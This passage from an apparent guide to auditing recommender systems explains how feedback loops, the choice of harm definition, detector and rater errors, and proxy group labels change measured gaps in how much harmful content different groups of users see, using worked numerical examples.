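The second loop arises because each model learns from what users chose among the previous model's recommendations. If the recommendations are skewed in one direction, the log becomes slightly more skewed in that direction after each round, even if nobody's taste changes.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give a formula for the lean towards popular items, and the same arithmetic works for harmful ones. If a log holds D interactions and K new ones arrive whose harmful share is θ points higher, the harmful share of the whole log rises by

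K × θ / (D + K)

Suppose 5% of the interactions in a group's log involve harmful content. If the group then adds a quarter as many new interactions, and 7% of those involve harmful content, the share in the log rises to 5.4%. If the next model again recommends harmful content at a slightly higher rate than the log contains, the share rises again.

The researchers then simulated 20 rounds of recommending and retraining with film ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women, and tracked how far each person's recorded mix of genres moved from its starting point. Women's records moved further than men's. They also moved towards the population average, which men dominated because they had supplied three quarters of the ratings. By the end, the two groups' records were much more alike than at the start.

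The study concerns popularity and film genres, but its result also matters for harm. In the previous section's example, the policy showed the weight-loss video to everyone when it could not tell group B from group A. If B's records drift towards A's, a system that could once tell the groups apart gradually becomes unable to. It then shows B what suits A, including items that harm only B. This loop can therefore make the two groups' feeds more similar while making one group worse off.

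The simulation probably overstates how fast this happens. Its users choose films by their position in the list, never by their own taste, so they cannot pass over recommendations that don't suit them. They also cannot add a film twice, so every film they add is new to their record. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the women's records changed, not their actual preferences.

A newer simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these restrictions. It uses purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from the music service Last.fm. Simulated users follow a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves, and the model retrains at intervals. When the researchers held that probability fixed and followed users over time, each user's consumption became less varied under every recommender they tested.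 Yet at the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption than those who followed them less. An auditor who compares heavy and light users of recommendations on a single date could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Less variety leaves less in the feed to dilute any harmful content, though it isn't the same as more harm.

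### Departure

People who have a bad time on a platform may leave. Their data leave with them, and so does their contribution to the average.

In the earlier example, a tenth of a platform's users have feeds that are half harmful, and prevalence is 5%. Suppose the platform has 900 users in group A and 100 in group B, the heavily exposed group. Each month 45 people join A and 5 join B, and 5% of each group leaves, so both groups stay the same size. If the harm then doubles B's monthly rate of leaving to 10%, B shrinks towards 50 people, where arrivals and departures balance again. Prevalence falls from 5% to 2.6%, although nobody's feed has improved. B's share of the training data also drops by almost half, so B has less influence on the next model.

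Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, work out when this process feeds on itself. Each group's size changes from one round to the next according to

users next round = users now × ν(R) + b

Here R is the group's average loss, which measures how badly the model serves the group. The share of users who stay at that level of loss is ν(R), and b is the number of newcomers. After each round, the system retrains to minimise the average loss over the remaining users.

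Start from the fairest position possible, with k groups of equal size and equal loss. Let d be the rate at which the share who stay falls as loss rises. Let S measure how strongly a small change in the mix of users shifts loss from one group to another. The fair position is unstable, so that any chance difference grows, if

S > k × (1 − ν) / d

In the paper's worked example, a system has to give everyone the same number. One group wants −1, the other wants +1, and the loss is the squared distance from what the user wanted. The fair answer is 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay each round is e^(−R), where R is their loss, then 37% stay, and d, the rate at which that share falls as loss rises, is also 0.37. The fair answer is unstable if S, the rate at which a group's loss falls as its share of users grows, is more than 2 × 0.63 / 0.37, or about 3.4. Here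 S is 4, so once one group is slightly larger, retraining moves the number towards what that group wants, and people in the other group leave faster. A small imbalance grows by about 10% a round.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a system that sorts items into two classes for two groups of 1,000 users. It worked equally well for both groups at first, but after 500 rounds hardly any users from one group remained. For a more realistic test, they had people use an autocomplete tool to copy out tweets, some in African-American English and some in standard American English, and asked whether they would keep using the tool. They fed the 1,000 responses into the model, so the departures in this test are projected from what people said.

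The condition applies to harmful content only where harm makes people leave. That is plausible for people who see material they never wanted, like group B with the weight-loss video. People absorbed by the material may stay longer, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where visits lengthen until the user suddenly quits. S also depends on how well the system can distinguish the groups. A system that can give each group its own recommendations has little need to serve one group at the other's expense, so the groups most at risk are those the system cannot identify.

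### Supply

Creators see which of their posts do well and make more like them. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a shift towards material known to earn engagement, such as emotionally charged or sensational posts. When a small group responds strongly to harmful content, creators therefore post more of it, and it also enters the pool of posts that the system considers recommending to everyone else.

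The two-group model with varying items illustrates the effect. Suppose that all the variation comes from the harmful items. With one harmful candidate for each place in the feed, 16% of A's feed and 69% of B's are harmful. With two, the system picks the more clickable of the pair, and the shares rise to 29% and 90%. With five, the shares are 58% and nearly 100%. The gap between the groups grows from 53 to 61 percentage points and then falls to 42, because B's share has almost no room left to rise while A's keeps rising.

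The best-documented real case concerns scam advertisers. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces Reuters' November 2025 report on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to one document, users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. According to others, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system delivers advertisements based on users' interests. This is the first loop again, except that the supplier pays to have the content shown. Scammers can use victims' money to buy more advertisements, and the system already has data on who tends to click.

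According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if Meta's software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspected advertisers more to win the auctions that decide which advertisement a user sees. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

Such a penalty can reduce total exposure to harmful content without reducing it for the most susceptible users. For example, a scam might earn $100 per victim in an auction where honest advertisers bid $0.05 per view.

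| Viewers | Share who fall for the scam | Value of a view to the scammer | Scam shown at the normal price ($0.05)? | Scam shown at double the price ($0.10)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 1 in 10,000 | $0.01 | No | No |
| Occasional clickers | 1 in 1,250 | $0.08 | Yes | No |
| Frequent clickers | 1 in 500 | $0.20 | Yes | Yes |

The numbers are invented, and Reuters' report does not break exposure down by type of user. Still, the example suggests that an auditor should ask Meta how penalty bids affect exposure among people who had clicked on scams before, as well as total exposure.

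A second Reuters report on the same page indicates that supply also reacts to enforcement. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta reduced the share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue earned through scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then paused the team's work and again admitted new Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that the earlier documents gave a selective picture. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026) explains that Meta can still reply before a final decision.

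### What damps a loop

These loops would push every feed to some extreme if nothing checked them. Most feeds don't get there, partly because people get bored. Jiang and colleagues include a simple case in which each showing changes a user's interest by k times its distance from a resting level. If k is −0.1, the distance shrinks by a tenth each time and the interest settles. Interest settles for any k between −2 and 0, whereas a positive k moves it further and further from the resting level. Boredom may not protect everyone equally, however. If most people tire of diet videos and a minority cannot stop watching them, boredom limits only the majority's exposure, and the gap between the two groups widens.

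Users can also actively avoid harmful content. People in the Loughborough study blocked triggering content, unfollowed accounts and reported advertisements, and some curated their feeds to favour mental-health content. The people whom the content harms have to make this effort, at moments when they may be least able to.

Studies of what people actually watch pose the most serious challenge to the idea of a runaway loop. Test accounts that blindly follow YouTube's recommendations tend to reach more extreme videos. Yet records of real users suggest that most viewers of such videos arrive from elsewhere, such as other websites, and do not see more of them deep into a long session. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation, based on a simulation of 600 users and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right, with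 a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. When users picked at random and began with one far-right item, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users picked according to their own preferences, they consumed far-right and far-left items less than if they had chosen freely from the whole catalogue. Most users passed over the extreme items, so the system came to recommend fewer of them.

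The simulation gives good reason to distrust any audit whose test accounts click at random, but weaker reason to think that vulnerable users are safe. It fixes each user's preferences in advance, which rules out the taste loop by assumption. Its result is also an average over users, most of whom place little value on the extreme items. And it treats choosing an item as a sign that the user values it, which the interviews about eating disorders call into question. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present the model as an existence proof, showing that one simple mechanism could reconcile the two sets of findings.

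### When a gap grows, settles or shrinks

The two users from the 35-item example can produce all of these outcomes once items vary. Suppose the difference between the harmful and the ordinary item's score varies from place to place following a bell curve, as in the previous section. Both users then see some items of each kind. An ordinary view still pulls the harmful score towards 0.20. The table shows the results for different strengths of a harmful view's pull and different spreads of the bell curve.

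| A harmful view pulls the score towards | Standard deviation of the difference | Harmful share at the start | Harmful share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 58% and 42% | 97% and 3% |
| 0.40 | 0.07 | 56% and 44% | 82% and 18% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 54% and 46% | 50% and 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 54% and 46% | 97% and 97% |

The user with the higher score is shown more harmful items, and viewing them raises that score further. If this increase is more than enough to sustain the lead, the gap between the two users grows. In the first three rows, this happens when the spread is below about 0.08, because the ranking then reacts sharply to small differences in score. The gap eventually stops growing because each further view moves the score less, and with a spread of 0.07 it stops well short of the extremes. When the spread is above about 0.08, variety among the items outweighs the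 lead, and the two users converge.

The tipping point also determines whether a correction lasts. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a one-time fix may fail because the loop keeps running and brings the disparity back. If a platform reset both users to 0.30, they would stay level in the third row. In the first two rows, they would diverge again as soon as chance gave one of them a few more harmful items than the other.

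In the last row, a harmful view changes a user's score more than an ordinary one does. An even mix of the two therefore raises both users' scores, with the second user's rising about 20 items later than the first's. The gap falls from eight points to zero while exposure almost doubles, so an audit that tracked only the gap would record an improvement.

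## Deciding what counts as harmful, and to whom

The models in the previous two sections classified every item as harmful or ordinary. In a real audit, the auditors have to choose a definition of harmful content, and their choice can determine which group looks worse off. The four main definitions are content that breaks the platform's rules, content that experts call risky, content that users say they did not want, and content followed by a measured bad outcome.

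### Four definitions

Pinterest measures harm by its own rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the daily share of views that went to content violating a given policy. A language model compares a sample of items with the written policy, and specialists check its work. This method is fast and repeatable, but it leaves out anything the rules allow, such as ordinary diet videos. If the model flags an item that barely complies with the policy, that counts as a labelling error, although Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that such items make the service worse for users.

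User reports and removals are easier to count than views of rule-breaking content, but they are poor substitutes. People who seek out harmful content may not report it, so a group whose members seek it out could look safe. Removals depend on how strictly a platform enforces its rules. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, only 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, barely more than the share of other tweets.

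Experts can judge harm beyond what the rules cover, but other raters may disagree with them. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had three kinds of rater judge the same 19,422 YouTube videos against a list of six kinds of harm, from misinformation to physical danger. Ten trained communication students, whom the study treats as experts, labelled 78% of the videos harmful, compared with 65% for paid crowdworkers and 54% for the language model GPT-4-Turbo. All three agreed that a video was harmful in only 26% of cases. The list also covers clickbait titles and video-game streams, which many viewers would not call harmful. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that designers usually decide what is good for users, and that the people who live with a system should share in setting its goals and measures.

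User-written content warnings come closer to this. Kovacs and colleagues matched film ratings with votes from the website Does the Dog Die?, and treated a warning as valid if at least 75% of voters agreed. In their tests, personalised recommenders suggested fewer items with warnings than users had in their histories. However, the ratings and votes come from different websites, so the data don't show which warnings each person wanted to avoid. The definition also leaves out harmful content that people want, such as weight-loss tips for someone with anorexia.

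Of the four definitions, a measured bad outcome is the closest to harm itself and the hardest to use. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reviews experiments in which young women felt worse about their bodies after watching pro-anorexia, dieting or appearance-focused videos. Evidence of lasting effects is much weaker. A study that followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months found none, but it was too small to detect most effects. Disordered eating can also lead people to engage with such videos. Among 252 students, those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating. Outcome data are therefore better for testing the other three definitions than for labelling individual items.

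### How the definition changes the gap

In a made-up example, group A sees 20 violent clips and 20 diet videos per 1,000 videos, while group B sees 10 violent clips and 30 diet videos. Only the violent clips break the rules, but experts call both kinds risky. People in A object to 10 of the violent clips and none of the diet videos. People in B object to all 10 violent clips and 20 of the diet videos. Body satisfaction drops after 2 of the 20 diet videos in A and 15 of the 30 in B.

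| Definition of harmful | Group A | Group B | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 20 | 10 | A sees twice as much |
| Experts call it risky | 40 | 40 | None |
| The viewer did not want it | 10 | 30 | B sees three times as much |
| A bad outcome followed | 2 | 15 | B sees 7.5 times as much |

Two studies of the same day on Twitter show a similar effect in real data. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counted attacks on political groups as hate speech and found that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, compared with 0.3% of Indonesian ones. Political attacks made up 66% of the German hate speech it counted. The 2026 study followed Twitter's policy, which did not protect political groups, and found shares of about 0.25% and 0.12%. The German share was then about twice the Indonesian one, down from about three times, and the difference fell from 0.7 percentage points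 to little more than 0.1. Both studies measured what people posted rather than what they saw, but an exposure gap would be just as sensitive to the definition.

An auditor should therefore choose the main definition before seeing the data, and publish the gap under at least one other.

### Harm that depends on the viewer

Some content is dangerous only to certain people. Kovacs and colleagues list 2,395 films with a warning for flashing lights, which most viewers can ignore but which can cause a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. Dieting and fitness videos can work in the same way for people with eating disorders. The label then belongs to an item and a viewer together:

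harm exposure of user u = sum over all items i of n(u, i) × h(u, i)

Here n(u, i) is the number of times the system showed item i to user u, and h(u, i) is 1 if the item is harmful to people like u and 0 otherwise. If platform rules define harm, h depends only on the item.

When a video's label depends on who is watching, groups with identical feeds can differ in their measured exposure to harmful content. If everyone sees 50 diet videos per 1,000, and these harm only people with eating disorders, that group's exposure is 50 per 1,000 and everyone else's is zero. This gap matters because a feed that suits most people is hurting others, even though the system treats both groups the same. An auditor should also report how many diet videos each group sees, so that readers can tell whether a gap comes from different feeds or from the same feed affecting groups differently.

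TikTok feeds seem to differ between users with and without eating disorders. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues describe an earlier study in which users donated records of over a million videos. Users with eating disorders were much more likely than others to receive dieting content, but only slightly more likely to engage actively with it, for example by liking it.

### Harm from repetition

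One "what I eat in a day" video may not harm a viewer who would be harmed by watching forty in an evening. Labelling videos one at a time cannot capture this harm, because no single video warrants the label "harmful".

Suppose a type of video is harmful only to people who see more than 20 a day. Everyone in group A sees 10 a day. In group B, three quarters of people see none and the rest see 40. The average is 10 in both groups, but nobody in A is over the limit and 25% of B is. In this case, the label should apply to a person's day or week of viewing rather than to each video.

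Existing research does not establish a limit above which repeated exposure becomes harmful. In interviews, young people recovering from eating disorders describe repeated exposure as harmful, but the long-term studies are few and small. An auditor who uses a limit should set it in advance and report how the gap in exposure between groups changes with higher and lower limits.

### Recovery videos on TikTok

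A single video can also both help and harm. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined the top 25 search results for each of ten TikTok hashtags about recovery from eating disorders. Of these 250 posts, 58.4% contained recovery themes, such as challenging guilt about food, and half contained elements that reinforce the disorder, such as before-and-after pictures or calorie counts. The categories overlapped. Another, mixed signals, covered 27.6% of posts and included recovery stories that advertised an app. One researcher led the coding, which involved much interpretation.

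The second part of the study used the TikTok records of 42 people with eating disorders, most of them young women with anorexia. On average, each person received 5,871 videos in a month, of which 139 had recovery hashtags and 39 had hashtags promoting eating disorders. People who received more of one kind also tended to receive more of the other, with a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how much each person used TikTok. About a quarter of the videos the researchers identified had both kinds of hashtag, and the main analysis left these out.

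An audit that relied on hashtags could badly undercount harm. If half of the 139 recovery videos also contained harmful elements, as in the search results, the monthly average would rise from 39 harmful videos to about 109. This estimate is rough because top search results may differ from what appears in people's feeds. Treating everything about eating disorders as harmful would be no better, since these users received three or four recovery videos for each one tagged as promoting the disorder. Labelling each video's supportive and harmful elements separately would record both, which a single label can't do.

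Griffiths and colleagues found no link between either kind of video and the severity of symptoms. But with 42 participants, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.41 or more, so the result does not show that the videos are harmless.

### Existing datasets

Several public datasets already have labels for sensitive content.

| Dataset | Items | Who labelled them | Main limit for an audit |
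|---|---|---|---|
| Films, Kovacs and colleagues | 32,604 films, 137 possible warnings | Website visitors, by vote | No votes for 79% of film-and-warning pairs |
| Fan fiction, Kovacs and colleagues | 306,111 stories, 36 kinds of warning | Users of the archive, through tags | Covers one unusual kind of content |
| MetaHarm, Jo and Wojcieszak | 19,422 YouTube videos, six kinds of harm | Students, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo | Chosen because they were likely to be harmful |
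| HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues | 240,000 tweets, eight languages and four countries | Three annotators per tweet | One day in 2022, text only |

None of them records what a platform's feed showed each user. An auditor can use them to test a definition or a detector, but not to measure an exposure gap.

### When a detector invents a gap

People cannot label everything in millions of feeds, so large audits use detectors, programs that flag items as harmful. A detector's *recall* is the share of harmful items it catches, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Write r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and θ for true prevalence. As Dobi and colleagues explain, the detector then gives

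measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Take two language groups in which true prevalence is 5%. The false-alarm rate is 1% in both, but the detector catches 80% of harmful items in the first language and only 40% in the second:

first group: 0.80 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 4.95%

second group: 0.40 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 2.95%

The audit reports a gap of two percentage points that does not exist. The same detector could also miss a real gap. If true prevalence in the second group were 10.1%, the detector would report 4.95% for both groups, even though the second saw twice as much harmful content.

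When harm is rare, false alarms distort measured prevalence more than missed items do. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a detector with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give an estimate of 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. If another group had the same true prevalence and recall but a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it would appear to see twice as much harm.

### Errors by dialect and language

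Researchers have known for years that detectors make different errors for different groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the early evidence. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from human annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

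*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model still scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, and found that their accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for texts in African American Language.

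Differences between languages are larger. Tonneau and colleagues measured *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector ranks hateful tweets above the rest. The best detector, Perspective API, scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. The Turkish sample contained almost as many hateful tweets as the French one, so rarity does not explain the low Turkish score. Perspective API does not officially support Turkish. The language model GPT-5.1 caught most hateful tweets, but only by also flagging many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, so an auditor should test the one in use.

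These errors can bias the measured gap in opposite directions. False alarms make people who read a lot of African American English appear to see more harm than they do, while low recall makes Turkish readers appear to see less. Recall can be very low even in a platform's own systems, as Meta found when its tools missed 98.5% of sensitive content (see "Recording what different groups are shown"). Assigning users to the wrong group adds a separate error (see "Deciding which groups of users to compare").

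Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to these errors. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues found that average precision across models and languages was 40% on academic datasets but 9.4% on a random sample of real tweets. Academic datasets contain far more hate speech than a typical day's tweets, and relatively little of the rude but not hateful language that detectors mistake for it.

### When raters disagree

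Auditors usually judge detectors against human labels, but people disagree about those labels. In *HateDay*, all three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets, but high agreement is almost automatic when harm is rare. Three raters who each flagged 1% of tweets at random would agree on 97% of them.

Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa measure agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the 2026 Twitter study, kappa was 0.71 for adult content, 0.50 for hate speech and 0.25 for scams. Among the crowdworkers in *MetaHarm*, alpha was 0.21.

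When agreement is low, the result depends heavily on the rule for combining votes. The table shows how many of 80,000 tweets in the 2026 study counted as scams under three rules.

| Raters who must call it a scam | Scams | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 955 | 1.2% |
| At least two | 148 | 0.19% |
| All three | 34 | 0.04% |

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, but some reflects their own views. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. If most raters share an outlook, a majority vote builds that outlook into the exposure gap.

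Strict instructions reduce disagreement. For *HateDay*, annotators followed detailed guidelines and practised on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7. That makes sense for an audit of whether posts break a written rule. But if an audit is about what people did not want to see, training raters to agree would remove the differences it is meant to measure. In both cases the audit report should describe the raters, and give agreement and prevalence for each group of users under more than one voting rule. An overall alpha can hide poor agreement on one group's content.

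### Correcting the estimate

If the error rates are known, an auditor can reverse the formula for measured prevalence:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that act as raters and estimates r and f from a hand-labelled sample. Each group needs its own sample, as the two-language example shows.

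| | First group | Second group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Detector alone | 4.95% | 2.95% | 2.0 |
| Corrected with the average recall, 60% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 3.4 |
| Corrected with each group's own recall | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |

Using one recall for both groups makes the false gap larger than no correction at all.

Even a separate correction can be imprecise. A random sample of 1,000 items from each group would contain only about 50 harmful ones, too few to pin down recall. *Prediction-powered inference*, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises, uses the same sample more efficiently. In its simplest form, the auditor takes the detector's figure for all items and adds the average difference between the human and the detector labels in the sample. In the second group the detector misses harmful items that make up 3% of the feed and wrongly flags 0.95%, so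 the estimate is 2.95% + 3% − 0.95% = 5%. With 1,000 hand-labelled items per group and a detector run on a very large number, the approximate 95% margins of error are:

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled sample alone | ±1.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.0 points | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.9 points | ±1.2 points |

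The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using the hand labels alone for the group on which the detector performs poorly. Even with the best method, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.5 points, so an auditor who expects a smaller gap needs more labels.

The validation sample must also resemble what users saw. If a detector does worse on widely viewed items, a sample that weights every item equally will understate its error rate on what users saw, so Dobi and colleagues draw validation items from the same view-weighted sample that they use to measure prevalence. Using error rates from another platform or period assumes that they carry over, which they may not. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger sample narrows the margin of error but does not remove this assumption.

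A correction formula cannot produce a reliable prevalence estimate when the detector finds almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a test of AI agents in which the detector flagged no faults but human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gave an estimate of zero or less. A measured prevalence near zero in one language may therefore mean only that the detector does not work in that language.

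Any correction also depends on which rater's labels are treated as the truth. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with the other's. An auditor can repeat the correction with each rater's labels, separately for each group, and publish the resulting range of gaps between groups.

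## Deciding which groups of users to compare

After labelling the content, an auditor has to decide which users' feeds to compare. The same feeds can show a large gap in exposure under one grouping and almost none under another. Auditors can group users by demographic traits such as age, sex, race or language, by vulnerability such as illness, low mood or debt, or by behaviour, including how much harmful content they saw.

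### Demographic groups

Most audits start with demographic groups, because discrimination law protects many of them and platforms already record some, such as stated age and language. But most members of any such group are not at special risk, and their feeds can swamp those of the few who are. Suppose that 3% of women and 1% of men on a platform have an eating disorder. Feeds are 20% harmful for people with a disorder and 1% harmful for everyone else. The averages are then

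women: 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 1% = 1.57%

men: 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.19%

An audit by sex finds a gap of 0.4 percentage points. The gap between people with and without an eating disorder is 19 points.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, found a similar pattern in the quality of recommendations. They had language models recommend films, jobs and music, and scored how well the results suited each user. They measured inequality in these scores with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when a few people have everything. For the best model on the film data, the index was 0.13 across 12 groups defined by sex, age and occupation, but 0.71 across individuals. The 0.71 is partly due to a hard test, in which about six in ten users got no matching film. Still, inequality was greater within groups than between them, however the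 researchers defined the groups.

### Vulnerable groups

Grouping users by vulnerability comes closer to identifying the people the content may harm, but platforms seldom record who is vulnerable. An outside auditor usually has to ask people about their health or finances, and those willing to answer and hand over their data may differ from those who refuse. The groups also tend to be small. One of the TikTok studies in the previous section had 42 participants with eating disorders.

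Vulnerability also changes over time. Someone in debt in January may be out of debt by June, and someone healthy at the start of a study may fall ill during it. An auditor should therefore record vulnerability before the period in which exposure is measured.

A platform could guess vulnerability from behaviour, for example by treating everyone who watches many dieting videos as at risk. But the system recommended many of those videos, so the "at risk" group would consist partly of people it had already shown dieting content. The audit would then be bound to find that this group sees more of it.

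### Groups defined by an outcome or by exposure

Grouping people by how they felt after using an app creates a less obvious version of this problem. Meta's study of teenagers, for example, identified those who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram and compared them with the rest (see "Recording what different groups are shown").

Suppose a platform assigns feeds at random, giving half its users feeds that are 10% harmful and the other half feeds that are 2% harmful. Later, 30% of the first half and 10% of the second feel worse. The people who feel worse had an average exposure of 8%, because three quarters of them come from the heavily exposed half. Everyone else had an average exposure of 5.5%. Comparing these two groups in an audit would show a gap of 2.5 points, even though all users were equally vulnerable and the system singled nobody out.

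The gap in exposure correctly describes what the two groups saw, but it does not prove that the system targets people who already felt bad. Asking about mood at the start of the study only partly solves this problem, because earlier exposure may have shaped that mood.

Grouping users by how much harmful content they saw guarantees a gap between the groups. If every user sees 200 posts and each post has the same 2% chance of being harmful, the average user sees four harmful posts, but by luck alone the most exposed tenth see 7.8 on average, more than twice as many as the rest. An auditor can remove this effect by choosing the most exposed users from one month's data and measuring their exposure in the next. Their average will fall back to about four if luck was the only cause, so an average that stays high shows that their feeds really do differ from other users' feeds.

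### Guessing who belongs to a group

When nobody has recorded users' groups, auditors often use *proxy labels*, which are guesses based on other data. LinkedIn has inferred age from graduation dates and gender from first names, and Airbnb has had people judge users' perceived race from names and photographs, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024).

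The best-known method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address using US census tables. For a person with surname s living in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / [the same product added up over all groups]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are White and 40% are Black, and an area is home to 0.01% of White Americans and 0.06% of Black Americans. The products are 0.006% for White and 0.024% for Black, so the probability that a person with that surname in that area is Black is 0.024 / 0.030, or 80%. Address can outweigh surname entirely, as it does in mock estimates from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for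 Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, by LinkedIn researchers Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), where a person named Johnson in a Puerto Rican postal area has an 89% probability of being Hispanic.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note that this is often implausible, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near one another.

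An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. *Thresholding* gives each person a single label if the probability is high enough. *Weighting* counts a person with an 80% probability of belonging to one group as 0.8 of a member of that group and 0.2 of a member of another. Meta uses thresholding. *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) set out the company's plans for measuring whether people's experience of its products differs by race. Meta now uses BISG to even out the audiences of some advertisements, and according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), it assigns a race when the probability passes 50%. LinkedIn uses weighting, partly to avoid assigning a race to anyone.

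### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose two groups are equally large, and harmful content makes up 10% of B's feeds and 3% of A's. Proxy labels are right for 80% of the people in each group, and the mistakes have nothing to do with what people see. Each labelled group is then a mixture:

labelled B: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 3% = 8.6%

labelled A: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.4%

If two groups are the same size and 80% of the group labels are right, a true ratio of 3.3 appears as 2.0, and a true difference of 7 percentage points appears as 4.2. With groups of equal size, labels that are right with probability a multiply the difference by 2a − 1, which is 0.6 here and zero at 50% accuracy.

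Labelling errors distort the measured ratio more when B is small. If B makes up a tenth of users, more of the people labelled B belong to A than to B, and the measured ratio drops to 1.6. An auditor therefore learns little from a platform-wide accuracy figure about how well the labels work for a minority.

| Case | Labelled B | Labelled A | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 3% | 3.3 | 7.0 |
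| Equal groups, random mistakes | 8.6% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| B is a tenth of users, random mistakes | 5.2% | 3.2% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Equal groups, mistakes linked to exposure | 11.4% | 1.6% | 7.1 | 9.8 |

### When wrong labels exaggerate a gap

The last row of the table has the same true figures and the same 80% accuracy, but the measured gap is too large. Members of B whom the proxy labels correctly see 12% harmful content, while those it labels as A see 2%. Members of A see 1.5% if labelled correctly and 9% if labelled as B. This can happen when exposure depends on the same data as the proxy, for example when the proxy uses postal areas and scam advertisers target some of those areas. The proxy then sorts people partly by exposure.

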